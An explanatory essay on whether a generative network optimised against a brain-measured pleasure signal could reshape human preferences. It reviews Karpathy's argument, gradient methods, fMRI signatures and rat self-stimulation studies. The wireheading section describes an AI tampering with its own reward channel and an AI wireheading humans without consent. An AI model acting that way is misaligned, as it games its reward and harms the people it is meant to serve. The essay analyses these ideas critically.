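# Optimising a neural network for the pleasure signal of a human brain, and what it would do to human values and agency

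## The question and the argument behind it

A generative model is a neural network that produces new images, video, music or text after training on many examples. Engineers can steer such a network to maximise any quantity they can measure, and that quantity is called its *objective*. One possible objective is the pleasure of the person watching. A *brain-computer interface* (a device that reads signals from a brain, sends signals into it, or both) might supply a *pleasure signal*, meaning any brain measurement that stands in for how good an experience feels. The network could then change its output until the signal stopped rising. This prospect raises worries about media and addiction. One might also conclude that if such a network could make people want its output more than their work or their friends, human preferences change too easily to serve as stable values.

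Andrej Karpathy, who ran AI at Tesla from 2017 to 2022 and has worked at OpenAI, made the technical half of the case in a post on X about Veo 3, Google's video generator. Blockchain.News' *Veo 3 AI Video Generation* (2025) dates the post to 2 June 2025, and a newsletter essay, The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Video Platforms Will Make TikTok Look Tame*, quotes it at length. Karpathy wrote that video platforms have so far worked with a finite set of clips that people make at some expense. The creators learn what viewers like, and the platform's software learns which clip to show to whom. He called this combination "a very, very poor optimizer", though one already good enough to addict people. Generated video differs because it comes from a neural network, which is differentiable, meaning that one can compute how a small change to any of its internal numbers would change its output. A company could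 therefore adjust the network directly to increase engagement, ad clicks or the widening of a viewer's pupils. He thought that even the cruder method of rewriting prompts without changing the network might be strong enough. He doubted that people would like what "optimal" looks like.

### From ranking to generating

Current recommender systems represent each video and each viewer as a list of numbers, and serve the videos whose numbers are closest to the viewer's. TensorFlow's *Efficient serving*, a guide for programmers, describes the task as finding a handful of candidates among as many as hundreds of millions within milliseconds. The system selects only from videos that already exist.

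R(x) is a viewer's response to a video x, however one measures it. Ranking searches a catalogue C for the video with the highest R, while generation searches everything the network can produce. A platform that can use both can do no worse than the best video in C, since it can always show that one. That follows from logic alone, but how far the best generated video would exceed the best human one depends on the shape of R, which is a fact about people. If human responses level off a little above the best existing material, even a perfect optimiser gains only a little.

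The Algorithmic Bridge is much bolder, and supposes that a dedicated network could make something ten or a hundred times more addictive than TikTok. No measurement stands behind those figures. On the most obvious measure they are impossible, because the essay has teenagers watching two or three hours a day and a tenfold increase on three hours does not fit into a day. (The essay's own worst case is twelve hours, a fourfold increase, which would be quite bad enough.)

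Cost was also an obstacle when Veo 3 was new. *fun with veo 3 and media generation* put the marginal price at $21 for a minute of silent video and $45 with sound. At that price, three hours of fresh, personal footage with sound would have cost $8,100 per viewer per day. The figure is now out of date, and a price is weak evidence of what is possible in principle. But the high cost explains why nobody could tell whether Karpathy was right just by looking at the platforms of 2025.

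A further complication is that people choose the objective. *OpenAI Sora 2 Team*, the venture-capital firm Sequoia Capital's summary of an interview with the makers of OpenAI's video app Sora, presents the team as optimising for creation over consumption. It also reports that when the team tested a feature that let them insert themselves into generated clips, those clips took over the internal feed within days. Stratechery's *Sora, AI Bicycles, and Meta Disruption* likewise describes the app as a way for everybody to become a TikTok creator. Neither source is a disinterested test, and a company can change its objective when revenue disappoints. Still, the staff who tried the app seem to have mostly wanted to see one another, whereas Karpathy's picture has no human creators in it.

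### Gradients, and how to search without one

Suppose the generator has a great many adjustable numbers, its parameters, written together as θ. It takes in some random noise z and turns it into a video x = G(z, θ). The objective is the average response over many draws of the noise:

J(θ) = E[ R(G(z, θ)) ]

The *gradient* of J is a list with one entry for each parameter, giving the rate at which J would rise if that parameter rose slightly. Engineers compute the gradient, move all the parameters a small step in the direction it indicates, and repeat from the new position. This procedure is called gradient descent because engineers usually use it to reduce an error, but it can increase a score if they change the sign. It is powerful because one calculation shows how to improve billions of parameters at once.

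By the chain rule, the gradient is a product of two factors. The first is how the video changes with a small change in the parameters, which can be computed because the network is differentiable. The second is how the viewer's response changes with a small change in each pixel, which cannot be computed in the same way because the brain is a *black box*. An experimenter can show a person a video and record the response, but cannot see the workings that produce it or read derivatives from them. So when Karpathy speaks of a differentiable process, he is right about the generator, but that provides only the first factor.

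The simplest way round this is to search by scores alone, as a breeder does. Valevicius (2024) tried this with fear in *Evolving synthetic images*. Twenty participants looked at generated images and rated their fear on a ten-point scale while a device recorded the electrical conductance of their skin, which rises with sweating. After every eight images, an evolutionary algorithm used the scores to recombine the lists of numbers from which the generator had made them, and the generator made the next eight from the results. Each condition ran for ten such generations. The algorithm used the fear ratings in one condition, the skin responses in another and random scores in a third. The random condition was needed because images may become more frightening or duller without selection, and only a rise beyond that drift is due to selection. This kind of arrangement, in which the response to one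 stimulus determines the next, is called a *closed loop*.

How well such a search works depends on the image generator as much as on the brain. The list of numbers behind each image is a point in the generator's latent space, where neighbouring points give similar images. Kempner Institute's *Kempner Researchers Harness Generative AI to Reveal What Neurons “Want”* describes work by Wang and Ponce in which activity recorded from a macaque's brain guided the search through the latent spaces of two different generators. The search easily finds images that excite a neuron strongly if the neuron's response rises steadily along some direction in the space. If the response rises and falls irregularly, it is a poor guide and the search has trouble finding such images. The same presumably holds for a pleasure signal, which may not vary smoothly across a generator's latent space.

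Another method recovers a gradient without differentiating the viewer. If p(x) is the probability that the network produces the video x, then

∇J = E[ R(x) ∇ log p(x) ]

and the right-hand side contains the viewer's score but not its derivative. In practice the network makes many videos, people (or their brains) score them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains systems by reward, uses this constantly. The price is noise: it takes a great many scores to get a usable estimate.

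Scores from a living viewer are slow to collect. A person who watches thirty-second clips for three hours a day yields 360 scores, one per clip. The image representation that Valevicius worked with has 768 dimensions. Changing each one slightly in turn to measure its effect on the score would take 769 viewings for a single optimisation step. That is more than two days of watching at three hours a day, even if the viewer's mood stayed constant. A platform with a million such viewers collects 360 million scores a day, but other people's scores are useful for any one viewer only to the extent that people resemble each other.

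This makes it attractive to replace the viewer with a model. An *encoding model* predicts brain activity from what a person sees, hears or reads. Because it is itself a neural network, engineers can differentiate it and run gradient descent against it for hours without needing a person to watch. But the optimiser then maximises the model's prediction, which is a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for the one that matters. *Evaling Video Slop* (Bril, 2026), a talk by an engineer at the chatbot company Character.ai, describes a more modest version of this problem. Bril starts from the premise that making a video has become easier than deciding whether it is any good. He built an automatic judge of video quality, found that it relied on shortcuts, and had to repair the data behind it. An optimiser with a faulty judge finds the faults, and finds more of them the harder it optimises,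 so a video with record predicted pleasure may give an actual person little pleasure.

### Two routes into the brain

Every method described so far raises the pleasure signal through the senses. The other way is to stimulate the brain directly, for instance with an electrode, which requires no video. Discussions of the subject mix up the two, which is a mistake because we can infer little about one from evidence about the other.

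On the perception route, the interface, if there is one, only reads brain activity. Spape (2021), for example, used implicit brain responses to steer an image generator towards faces that a particular person would find attractive. *Generative AI-based closed-loop fMRI system* (2024) proposes a setup in which a generator creates stimuli to induce a chosen mental state in a person in a brain scanner, while that person tries to reach a different one. The proposal has no results yet, but its design highlights that viewers can resist. People look away, get bored and remember having seen similar things before, and anything that reaches the brain through the eyes has to overcome these responses.

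Karpathy singles out video because it can carry so much information into the brain. *Building for Voice In, Visuals Out* (Pike, 2026) quotes a later remark in which he estimates that about a third of the brain is devoted to vision and calls it a ten-lane superhighway for information. That may well be right, but getting more information into the brain doesn't necessarily give more control over pleasure, since even a two-word text message can make someone happy for days.

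These defences count for much less against electrical stimulation of the brain, since the current does not have to interest the person receiving it. The effects of electrodes on animals and patients are therefore no evidence that a picture could do the same. If optimised images turned out to be only mildly pleasant, that would also be no reason to worry less about electrodes.

### Wireheading

Larry Niven coined the usual name for the extreme case, "wirehead", in his 1969 novella "Death by Ecstasy". It refers to a person with an implant that sends current to the brain's pleasure centre. Niven drew on 1950s experiments in which James Olds and Peter Milner fitted rats with electrodes. Most of his wireheads die because they neglect to eat. His stories also include a device called a tasp, which stimulates the pleasure centre from a distance, without surgery. His characters regard using it on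 someone without consent as a violation.

*Wireheading* now means producing reward directly, without the events that normally earn it, and writers on AI apply the word to machines as well as people. A machine wireheads when it tampers with its own reward channel and neglects the task the reward was for. *Wireheading*, a reference entry on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, connects the two uses. If a machine were instructed to increase human happiness, the simplest way might be to wirehead the humans, with or without their consent. The entry draws on the computer scientist Steve Omohundro's argument that pleasure is something like the brain's measurement of how well things are going, and that corrupting a measurement is easier than making things go well.

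The entry also allows a wider sense of wireheading, which includes cocaine, cigarettes and gambling because they produce the good feeling without the things people value. It is unclear whether an optimised video feed would count. Laughing at a comedy is a normal way to get pleasure, and a somewhat funnier comedy is hardly wireheading. If the feed does count, the difference is one of degree, and anyone who classes it as wireheading has to say at what point the pleasure no longer comes with what people value.

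The entry itself points out a second weakness in the argument. Reward and pleasure may be different things, so stimulation could make a person keep pressing the button without making them happy. Neuroscientists distinguish *liking*, the felt pleasantness of an experience, from *wanting*, the motivational pull towards it. The entry replies that there seems to be no reason why a form of wireheading that does produce pleasure could not be found. That may be true, but the absence of known obstacles is weak support for this claim about brains.

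### The argument in steps

With these pieces in place it is possible to write the argument down:

1. Some measurement of a person's brain or body tracks how much pleasure that person feels.
2. An optimiser can adjust content, or stimulation, until that measurement rises well above the level that ordinary life produces.
3. People with access to the result choose it over their ordinary pursuits, and go on choosing it.
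4. Their preferences change as a result: they come to want it more and other things less.
5. Therefore what people prefer now is no stable guide to what they value.

Evidence that pleasure can be measured has to come from comparing brain recordings with people's own reports of how they feel. Pupil dilation alone is not enough, because pupils widen in dim light and under mental strain as well as in delight. Karpathy's argument does not need pleasure to be measurable, since it can be based on engagement and ad clicks, which are easy to count. But it is then an argument about wanting rather than pleasure, and does not support a conclusion about irresistible bliss.

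Closed-loop experiments and encoding models are relevant to the claim that an optimiser can greatly increase the pleasure signal. To support it, they have to show that optimised material raises the person's own response more than good ordinary material does, and preferably that it raises their reported pleasure more too.

Whether the result would beat ordinary pursuits depends on how people behave over time. Animal experiments and patients' reports provide evidence about the stimulation route, and the record of deployed recommender systems provides evidence about the perception route. Long-term studies of happiness are also relevant because of *hedonic adaptation*, the tendency of felt happiness to drift back towards an earlier level after circumstances change. Researchers can ask people in surveys what they would choose, but what people say about a machine they have never tried is not the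 same as what they would do with one at home. Heroin is at least one precedent that counts against the premise. It is intensely pleasant by most accounts, yet most people who know this leave it alone because they can foresee what it would do to them.

The fourth premise is easily confused with the third. A person who watches twice as much video because the videos are better has not shown any change in preference. A *preference shift* is a change in what a person wants that is caused by the system serving those wants. It has occurred only if the person would now choose differently between the same options, and would not have come to do so without the system. Testing for this takes measurements before and after, and a comparison group. Formal models can show when shifting users' preferences would help an optimiser meet its objective, but they cannot establish that a real optimiser has shifted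 them.

That leaves the conclusion, and it does not follow from the four premises as they stand. It needs a further one, roughly:

(4a) If such a process can change a preference, then that preference was no guide to the person's values in the first place.

This is a philosophical claim, and no experiment will settle it. As worded, it is surely too strong. A severe enough blow to the head can change nearly anything about a person, including the belief that seven is a prime number, and nobody concludes that the belief was unreliable before the blow. To be plausible, (4a) needs conditions on how easily the preference can be changed and on whether the person would approve of the change on informed reflection (such approval of one's own desires is called *reflective endorsement*). Much of the dispute is about what those two conditions should be.

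The people who warn of this danger do not seem to accept (4a) themselves. The Algorithmic Bridge ends by predicting that the part of us that likes sugar and cigarettes will love optimised video while all the other parts curse it. If that is right, something in viewers will still judge the new preference to be bad, and it looks much like a stable value. The sceptical conclusion requires that viewers also stop making this judgement.

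## What brain measurements can tell about pleasure

The argument's first premise was that pleasure can be measured. An optimiser also needs that measurement to be a single number that rises whenever an experience gets better and falls whenever it gets worse, whether the experience is a joke or a slice of cake. Berridge and Kringelbach (2015), in *Pleasure systems in the brain*, offer some evidence that such a number could exist. In human brain scans, different pleasures activate surprisingly similar circuitry, which suggests to them a "common neural currency". But their work is also the main reason for caution, because they divide reward into separate parts, and pleasure is not the part that is easiest to find in the brain.

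### Liking and wanting in rats

Liking and wanting usually occur together, so we cannot distinguish them by watching everyday behaviour. A rat that starts eating more sugar may like it more, or it may want it more while liking it the same amount.

The *taste-reactivity test* avoids this problem by putting the taste directly into the animal's mouth. Murata and Berridge (2026), in *Hedonic hotspot in rat olfactory tubercle*, infused a millilitre of weak sugar solution through a tube over one minute, filmed the rat's face and paws, and scored the video frame by frame. Rhythmic tongue movements and paw licking count as liking, while gaping, head shaking and rubbing the chin on the floor count as disgust. Human infants and other primates make many of the same faces. The rat doesn't have to approach anything or choose to swallow, whereas *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum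 roles in eating and hunger* explains that tests based on voluntary eating depend on motivation as well as pleasantness.

The test changed what neuroscientists think about dopamine, a chemical messenger that some neurons deep in the brain release into reward areas. In the 1980s the dominant theory was that dopamine produces pleasure, and Robinson and Berridge recall in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* that they believed it too. But the theory fitted addiction badly, because it implied something nobody believed about addicts. Drugs can make the dopamine system more sensitive, so if dopamine produced pleasure, addicts should enjoy their drug more and need less of it.

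Destroying a rat's dopamine projections with a toxin, or blocking its dopamine receptors, changes how much the rat chooses to eat but does not seem to change its facial reactions to tastes. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, a review, reports that excess dopamine activity has the opposite effect on wanting and also does not change liking. In people, according to the review, drugs that block dopamine receptors and diets that reduce dopamine release lowered reports of wanting more food, cocaine or heroin, but not ratings of how pleasant these were.

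To find what produces liking if dopamine does not, Berridge's group has injected tiny amounts of drugs into different parts of rats' brains and repeated the taste test. A place where such an injection increases liking reactions is called a *hedonic hotspot*. The known ones include parts of the nucleus accumbens and the ventral pallidum (two reward areas deep in the brain), parts of the orbitofrontal cortex and the insula, and a nucleus in the brainstem. Murata and Berridge found another in the inner part of the olfactory tubercle. Three different drugs injected there raised the number of liking reactions to between 173% and 198% of normal. In the outer part of the tubercle, an opioid drug reduced them to 61% of normal. The nearest injection sites in the two groups of rats were about 0.6 mm apart.

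The groups had only 13 and 12 rats, and each drug was tested at only one dose, so the exact percentages shouldn't carry much weight. The drugs had no visible effect until the rats received sugar, so the hotspot amplifies the pleasantness of a sensation but does not seem to create any by itself. One of the three drugs, muscimol, inhibits neurons, whereas the opioid increased a chemical marker of neural activity around the injection site. Both nearly doubled liking, so even inside a hotspot, more activity does not reliably mean more pleasure. Murata and Berridge suggest that silencing the local neurons releases others further along the circuit from inhibition.

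They also checked whether the opioid injection had activated the other hotspots, as it should if the hotspots form one network. Activity rose in two of them, but neither increase was statistically significant after correction for the 22 regions tested. The increase that remained significant was in the ventral tegmental area, which supplies dopamine to the reward system. So even an injection that increases liking seems to have its clearest distant effect on the system for wanting.

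*Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* describes the liking circuit as small, chemically restricted and easily disrupted, and the wanting circuit as large and robust. This difference may explain why intense pleasures are rarer in life than intense desires. It also means that a crude instrument measuring the reward system will mostly detect wanting.

### Dopamine as a prediction error

Dopamine also has a well-supported role in learning. In the 1990s the neurophysiologist Wolfram Schultz recorded dopamine neurons in monkeys and found that they fired in a burst when juice arrived unexpectedly. Once a monkey had learned that a light came before the juice, the neurons fired in a burst at the light and no longer did so at the juice. If the juice then failed to arrive, their firing dropped below its resting rate.

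This pattern matches a quantity from reinforcement learning, the *reward prediction error*:

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

Here r is the reward just received, V(now) is the future reward the animal expected a moment ago, and V(next) is the future reward it expects from here on. The factor γ, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The animal then corrects its expectation by a fraction of the error, so it predicts better next time.

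Suppose a drop of juice is worth 10, no other reward follows it, and the monkey corrects half of its prediction error each time. The first drop produces an error of 10, the second 5, and the third 2.5. By the tenth drop the error is about 0.02, yet the monkey presumably enjoys the juice about as much as it did at the start, or a little less if it is getting full. Pleasant surprises do feel good, so prediction error and pleasure can occur together. But a warm bath is still pleasant when it is entirely expected, so a signal that is zero for expected rewards doesn't measure that pleasure.

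### Looking for pleasure in human scans

Most human evidence comes from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), because researchers don't inject drugs into healthy people's brains to test the effect on pleasure. The scanner divides the brain into small blocks called voxels and detects changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity. Researchers have found activity related to pleasantness in the nucleus accumbens, the insula, the orbitofrontal cortex (just above the eyes) and several other places. *Reconceptualizing anhedonia* distinguishes areas that cause pleasure from areas that code for it. Rodent experiments identify causes because the experimenter changes an area and observes what happens, while most scans only show that activity and pleasure increase together.

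That would be enough for an optimiser if the coding were simple. Sagar, Zelano and Kahnt (2026), in *Separable and integrated pleasantness coding for appetitive and aversive odors*, analysed scans of three people who each spent 18 hours being scanned while they smelled and rated 160 odours. Models trained on each person's own data predicted the pleasantness of single sniffs from the orbitofrontal cortex with a correlation of 0.145, where 1 would be perfect and 0 useless. The correlation was 0.113 for the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a neighbouring area that many researchers associate with value.

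Sagar and colleagues then trained a model only on unpleasant odours and tested whether it could rank the pleasant ones, and did the reverse as well. The model did no better than chance in any brain area, although it should have if the brain had a single scale from unpleasant to pleasant. In the orbitofrontal cortex it did slightly but significantly worse than chance (a correlation of −0.068), because the patterns for very unpleasant odours resembled those for very pleasant ones. *Salience*, meaning how strongly good or bad an odour was, carried over from one kind of odour to the other. The effect is small and comes from three people. The other models showed that the orbitofrontal cortex also contains information about whether an odour is good or bad, so a decoder trained on both kinds can use it. But a decoder trained on only one kind may have learned the wrong scale, and its accuracy on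 that kind won't show this.

Other teams have tried to build a *neural signature*, a fixed set of weights spread over many voxels. To use one, a researcher multiplies the activity of each voxel, xᵢ, by its weight, wᵢ, and adds up the results:

signature score = Σ wᵢxᵢ

In *Brain representations of affective valence and intensity in sustained pleasure and pain* (2024), Lee, Lee and colleagues scanned 58 people while a tube delivered chocolate, water or capsaicin, the compound that makes chillies burn. The participants rated how pleasant or unpleasant they felt from moment to moment. Activity in seven of 48 candidate brain regions could predict ratings of both the chocolate and the capsaicin. From those seven regions, the team trained one signature for *valence* (how good or bad the feeling was) and one for *intensity* (how strong it was, in either direction). They then tested both signatures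 on 62 new people without adjusting the weights.

| What the signature predicts | Average correlation, original 58 people | Average correlation, 62 new people |
|---|---|---|
| Valence | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Intensity | 0.25 | 0.16 |

The valence signature worked on people outside the original group with barely any loss of accuracy, which is a real achievement. But it is very weak, since a correlation of 0.10 corresponds to about 1% of the variation in someone's ratings. In the original group, a related model that only had to tell chocolate from burning chilli was right 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. During the chocolate alone, which is the case that matters for optimising pleasure, the correlation was only 0.08 for the valence signature and 0.23 for the intensity signature.

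The nucleus accumbens and the ventral pallidum, where the rat hotspots lie, were among the 48 candidates, but neither significantly predicted ratings of pleasure or pain. This counts against using them to measure pleasure. It doesn't rule out a role for them in human pleasure, since they are small and an fMRI scan blurs them.

A weak signal can still be useful if one averages enough readings. Suppose that one clip gives a viewer one standard deviation more pleasure than another, and that the signal correlates with pleasure at 0.10. The average signals will then differ by only about 0.1 standard deviations. With n readings of each clip, that difference is twice its standard error when

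0.1 = 2√(2/n), which gives n = 800.

Lee and colleagues used 25-second readings, so comparing the two clips would take about eleven hours in the scanner. The viewer would also have to enjoy each clip as much on the eight-hundredth showing as on the first. Pooling data from many viewers would reduce the time each spends in the scanner, provided that their brains are similar enough.

The parts of the cortex that respond to reward may differ from person to person. *Effects of working memory and reward reactivity on externalizing behaviors* mapped which parts responded significantly in each participant of a large American study of child development. Even where these responses overlapped most, only 5.21% of participants showed a significant response while anticipating a reward, and 10% on receiving one. Noise in the individual scans probably explains some of the low overlap. Still, a signature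 for the average brain may leave out much of what is particular to one person, which matters because the optimiser in question would be fitted to one person.

Signatures trained on gains and losses look much more accurate. In *Using machine learning to determine a functional classifier of reward responsiveness*, a model trained on 65 adolescents told reward from punishment with 81% accuracy. But it only had to distinguish two kinds of event chosen by the experimenters, which is far easier than following a feeling as it rises and falls. *A randomized proof-of-mechanism trial of TNF antagonism for motivational anhedonia* took a signature trained on winning and losing money and applied it while people decided whether rewards were worth an effort. It separated high-value from low-value trials by about one standard deviation, which is a large difference. This suggests that the signature tracks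 how much a reward is worth to a person, which can be a lot even when the person isn't enjoying anything at that moment.

There is one hint that the chemistry of liking in rats carries over to people. The brain has its own opioids, which act on the same receptors as the opioid drug in the hotspot experiments. *Pleasurable music activates cerebral µ-opioid receptors* reports this effect in people, using fMRI and positron emission tomography (PET), a scan that follows a radioactive tracer through the brain. Music contains no drug or sugar, so this is decent evidence that sound can affect the opioid system. This kind of PET measurement is unusable as a signal for an optimiser, because each one takes many minutes and needs a dose of tracer.

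### What the devices can reach

A home device would record much less than a research scanner. The main ways of measuring brain activity differ in what they can detect and who has access to them.

| Method | Finest detail | Delay | Access to deep reward areas | Who has it in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalp EEG (electrodes on the head that record voltage) | Centimetres | Milliseconds | Very little | Hospitals, laboratories and buyers of consumer headsets |
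| fMRI | About 1 to 3 mm | About 5 seconds | Yes, with blurring | Hospitals and universities |
| Implanted electrodes | Single neurons | Milliseconds | Only where a surgeon has put them | Patients and research volunteers |

EEG is the only one of these methods that a media company could plausibly send to its customers. Researchers have put the electrodes in the ear to help choose music. EEG tracks fast changes in brain activity, but the skull blurs the voltages, and electrodes on the scalp can pick out almost nothing from a small structure in the middle of the head. An EEG decoder of pleasure therefore has to rely on activity near the brain's surface that happens to accompany pleasure.

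fMRI can measure activity in the deep areas. Its delay is tolerable for half-minute clips, but makes it hard to tell which second of a clip was pleasurable. Finer spatial detail is possible but difficult to get. *Imaging joy with generalized slice dithered enhanced resolution and SWAT reconstruction* used a new technique to scan joy with voxels of one cubic millimetre. It found activity in the nucleus accumbens of individual people, but with so few participants the result did not reach significance for the group. A cubic millimetre is still coarse compared with the rat experiments, where the opioid strongly activated a volume of only about 0.04 cubic millimetres. Human hotspots, if they exist, may well be larger, but no one has mapped them with injections.

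Implants record brain activity with the necessary detail and speed, but surgeons place them in the wrong areas for measuring pleasure. *Superintelligence, Superintimate*, an essay on AI in brain implants, describes a system that let a person who could not speak produce 62 words a minute. It records 192 channels of neural activity in 50-millisecond steps from the motor areas that would normally move the mouth. Adaptive implants for Parkinson's disease read a rhythm in the subthalamic nucleus, another movement area, and adjust their stimulation to match. Neither kind of implant needs to measure pleasure. The best opportunity to record from human reward areas probably comes from people with severe epilepsy, who sometimes spend a week or two in hospital with electrodes deep in the brain so that doctors can find the source of their seizures.

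The essay calls for regulators to keep roughly this arrangement by limiting commercial decoding to motor areas unless the patient has consented to more. It also cites a study in which a model reconstructed language from fMRI scans, but participants could spoil the result by deliberately thinking of something else. It is less clear whether people could spoil a reading of their pleasure, since it is easier to think about something else than to stop enjoying a song.

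### From activity back to feeling

Even a perfect recording would leave a problem of inference. Experiments show how often an area is active when people feel pleasure. An optimiser needs the reverse, how likely pleasure is when the area is active, and Bayes' theorem relates the two:

P(pleasure | activity) = P(activity | pleasure) × P(pleasure) / P(activity)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that one moment in five is pleasant, and that a brain area is active in 80% of pleasant moments and 40% of the others. Then P(activity) is 0.16 + 0.32 = 0.48, and the chance that a moment is pleasant when the area is active is 0.16/0.48, or one third. A device that reported pleasure whenever the area was active would be wrong two times out of three, even though the area is active twice as often in pleasant moments as in others.

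Researchers reduce this problem by calibrating against people's own ratings, as Lee and colleagues did. Calibration works less well than it seems to, because it takes place in ordinary conditions. Let L be liking and W be wanting, and suppose that a signal m depends on both:

m = aL + bW

In ordinary conditions people mostly want what they like, so W is close to L and m is close to (a + b)L. Any values of a and b with the same sum will then fit the ratings about equally well, including a = 0, where the signal reflects liking only through its correlation with wanting. An optimiser that finds a way to raise W alone will raise m as well, and the calibration will not have shown that this could happen. Testing for this requires situations in which liking and wanting differ, as in the dopamine experiments, and few studies of brain signatures include any.

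Expectations also affect the response to a pleasurable sensation. In *The expectations humans have of a pleasurable sensation asymmetrically shape neuronal responses*, researchers squirted hot sauce into the mouths of people in a scanner, sometimes after showing them a picture indicating how spicy it would be. Negative expectations lowered the pleasure people reported and raised activity in a network associated with pain. This counts in favour of brain signatures, since the brain measure and the reports moved in compatible directions. But the sauce only partly determined the response, so the same clip will score differently for an optimiser depending on what the viewer has heard about it.

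Liking reactions also differ from felt pleasure. Kringelbach and Berridge (2009) hold that the core reactions hotspots produce need not be conscious, and that the orbitofrontal cortex and related areas turn them into a conscious feeling. If so, a reading from a hotspot could rise without the person noticing anything. Reading only from the cortex has another problem, because Sagar and colleagues found it difficult to tell very good from very bad there.

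### What an optimiser would be pushing up

A network optimised for dopamine bursts would favour erratic or steadily improving content, rather than aim for the most enjoyable video. If every clip in a feed is worth 10, the viewer soon learns to expect 10, and there is no prediction error and so no burst. If each clip is instead worth 10 or 0 with equal probability, much like a slot machine, the viewer learns to expect 5, and half the clips keep producing an error of +5. The errors of −5 cancel these in the long run, so this works only if the signal registers bursts better than dips. The network could also make each clip better than the last. If the viewer corrects half of each error, every clip must beat the previous one by half the error to keep the surprise constant, and the network eventually runs out of better clips.

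Lee and colleagues' intensity signature is more accurate than their valence signature, but it doesn't distinguish pleasure from pain, so an optimiser might score highly on it with a video that burns like capsaicin. The valence signature does rise with pleasantness, but about 99% of what moves its score is something else, and an optimiser that pushes hard on it will probably find patterns that raise the score in those other ways. An optimiser given a signature of monetary value might learn to show viewers things they would work to obtain, which is closer to advertising than to giving them pleasure.

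A reliable measure of liking itself would come closest to the pleasure signal that the argument assumes, and it would be a less frightening objective than the others. Berridge points out that liking alone is a triggered state, with no object of desire and no motivation to get more. People normally come to want what they like, so very pleasant videos would presumably attract them. But strengthening that attraction would not raise the score of an optimiser that measured only liking, and a viewer might enjoy the videos enormously and then stop watching.

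## Stimulating reward areas directly: animal experiments and patient reports

Researchers can avoid most of the difficulties of measuring pleasure by letting an animal or person control an electrode in a reward area of their own brain and observing whether they choose to use it again. These experiments are the most direct evidence for the argument's third premise, that people with access to an optimised reward would choose it over their ordinary pursuits. Most of the evidence comes from rats. The human evidence consists of a few striking cases, which people usually retell without the details that make them hard to interpret.

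### How hard rats will work for current

According to the National Academy of Sciences' *Biographical Memoirs* (1999), James Olds put a rat with an electrode in its brain into an open field at McGill University in 1953 and used a hand-held button to give it quarter-second bursts of current. The rat kept going back to the place where it had received the last burst. Olds and his colleague Peter Milner then let rats deliver the current themselves, and reported in 1954 that the rats would repeatedly stimulate their own septal area, a region deep in the front half of the brain.

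*Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) describes the method and the experiments that followed. A rat lived with a pair of fine silver wires in its brain, and stepping on a pedal sent a weak current through them. Each press delivered at most half a second of current, and the rat had to let go and press again to get more. The pedal stood in front of the only opening in the box, so rats stepped on it about 25 times in the first hour even when it delivered no current, and five times an hour or less after that. They pressed 200 times or more in the first hour when the current was rewarding, but left the pedal alone after two or three presses when it was unpleasant.

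How fast a rat pressed depended on where the electrode was. Rats pressed at some of the highest rates when it was in the hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain that helps to control hunger and sexual behaviour.

| Electrode site | Presses per hour |
|---|---|
| Midbrain, near the interpeduncular nucleus | Up to 7,000 |
| Back of the hypothalamus | Often about 5,000 |
| Preoptic area, just in front of the hypothalamus | About 3,000 |
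| Front of the hypothalamus | 400 to 1,100 |
| Front of the forebrain | About 200 |

Rewarding sites were also common. In an early experiment with 76 electrodes, placed roughly at random in the middle and front of the brain, rats worked for the current at 36 sites and avoided it at 11. At the other 29, it had no effect on their motivation.

The famous press rates are a poor measure of how strong the reward is. Each press delivers a burst of up to half a second, so a rat that presses 7,000 times an hour, or almost twice a second, is keeping the current on for as much of the time as the apparatus allows. If each press had delivered a minute of current, the same rat might have pressed sixty times an hour and wanted the current just as much. *Validation and extension of the reward-mountain model* (Breton, Mullett and colleagues, 2013) addresses this problem by relating how vigorously an animal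 seeks a reward to both the strength of the reward and how much work the animal must do to get it. Varying the two separately helps show which stage of the process a drug or hunger affects.

Olds also had better tests of how strong the drive was. In one, a rat could stimulate itself three times at one lever, then had to cross an electrified grid to get three more at a second. The experimenters raised the shock to the rat's feet until it stopped crossing. Well-fed rats endured far more pain for brain stimulation than rats that had not eaten for 24 hours endured for food. Olds concluded that the drive for stimulation was, in some cases, at least twice as strong as a day's hunger.

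He also worried that the pedal-pressing might be a kind of compulsion caused by sitting in a small box, so he had rats run a maze for the current. The most important result is the time they took on the first run of each day, which averaged over 100 seconds on the first day, then about 50, 30 and 12. The rats had received no current since the day before, so they must have remembered it and gone looking for it. A reflex set off by the previous burst cannot explain this.

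### Choosing current over food

People who say that rats will starve for brain stimulation usually have in mind an experiment that Aryeh Routtenberg and Janet Lindy reported in 1965. The rats had a limited time each day to press for food or for stimulation, and some of them spent it on stimulation even though they were starving. This is the closest result in the animal literature to the third premise, because the rats gave up an ordinary pursuit, eating, that was still available to them.

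The time limit matters, however. Valenstein and Beer (1964), in *Continuous opportunity for reinforcing brain stimulation*, let one rat stimulate itself whenever it liked for 20 days. It averaged 29.2 presses a minute, or about 42,000 a day, and showed no sign of stopping when the experimenters ended the test. It must also have eaten, drunk and slept, since a rat can't live for 20 days otherwise. This is only one rat, but it suggests that starvation depends on forcing the animal to choose between food and stimulation within a short period, a limit that a person with a device at home wouldn't face.

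Rats may also be unusually keen on self-stimulation. *BRAIN STIMULATION, EXPERIENCE, AND BEHAVIOR*, a 1962 study of monkeys and cats, found that animals variously sought, avoided or ignored self-stimulation, and that all the cats ignored it. The responses did not correlate significantly with the electrode's position, but they did depend on the animal's earlier preferences and could reverse once the animal had learned that the current was a meaningful cue. Some of the tests used current that the animals could only just detect, which may have been too weak to be rewarding. Even so, the study is a reason not to assume that every brain would respond like those of the rats in the small box.

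### Why pressing does not establish pleasure

All these experiments measure wanting, meaning what an animal will do to get the current, and they don't establish whether the animal likes it. The rat data suggest that the current often works by producing desire, so an animal might cross an electrified grid to get it even without enjoying it.

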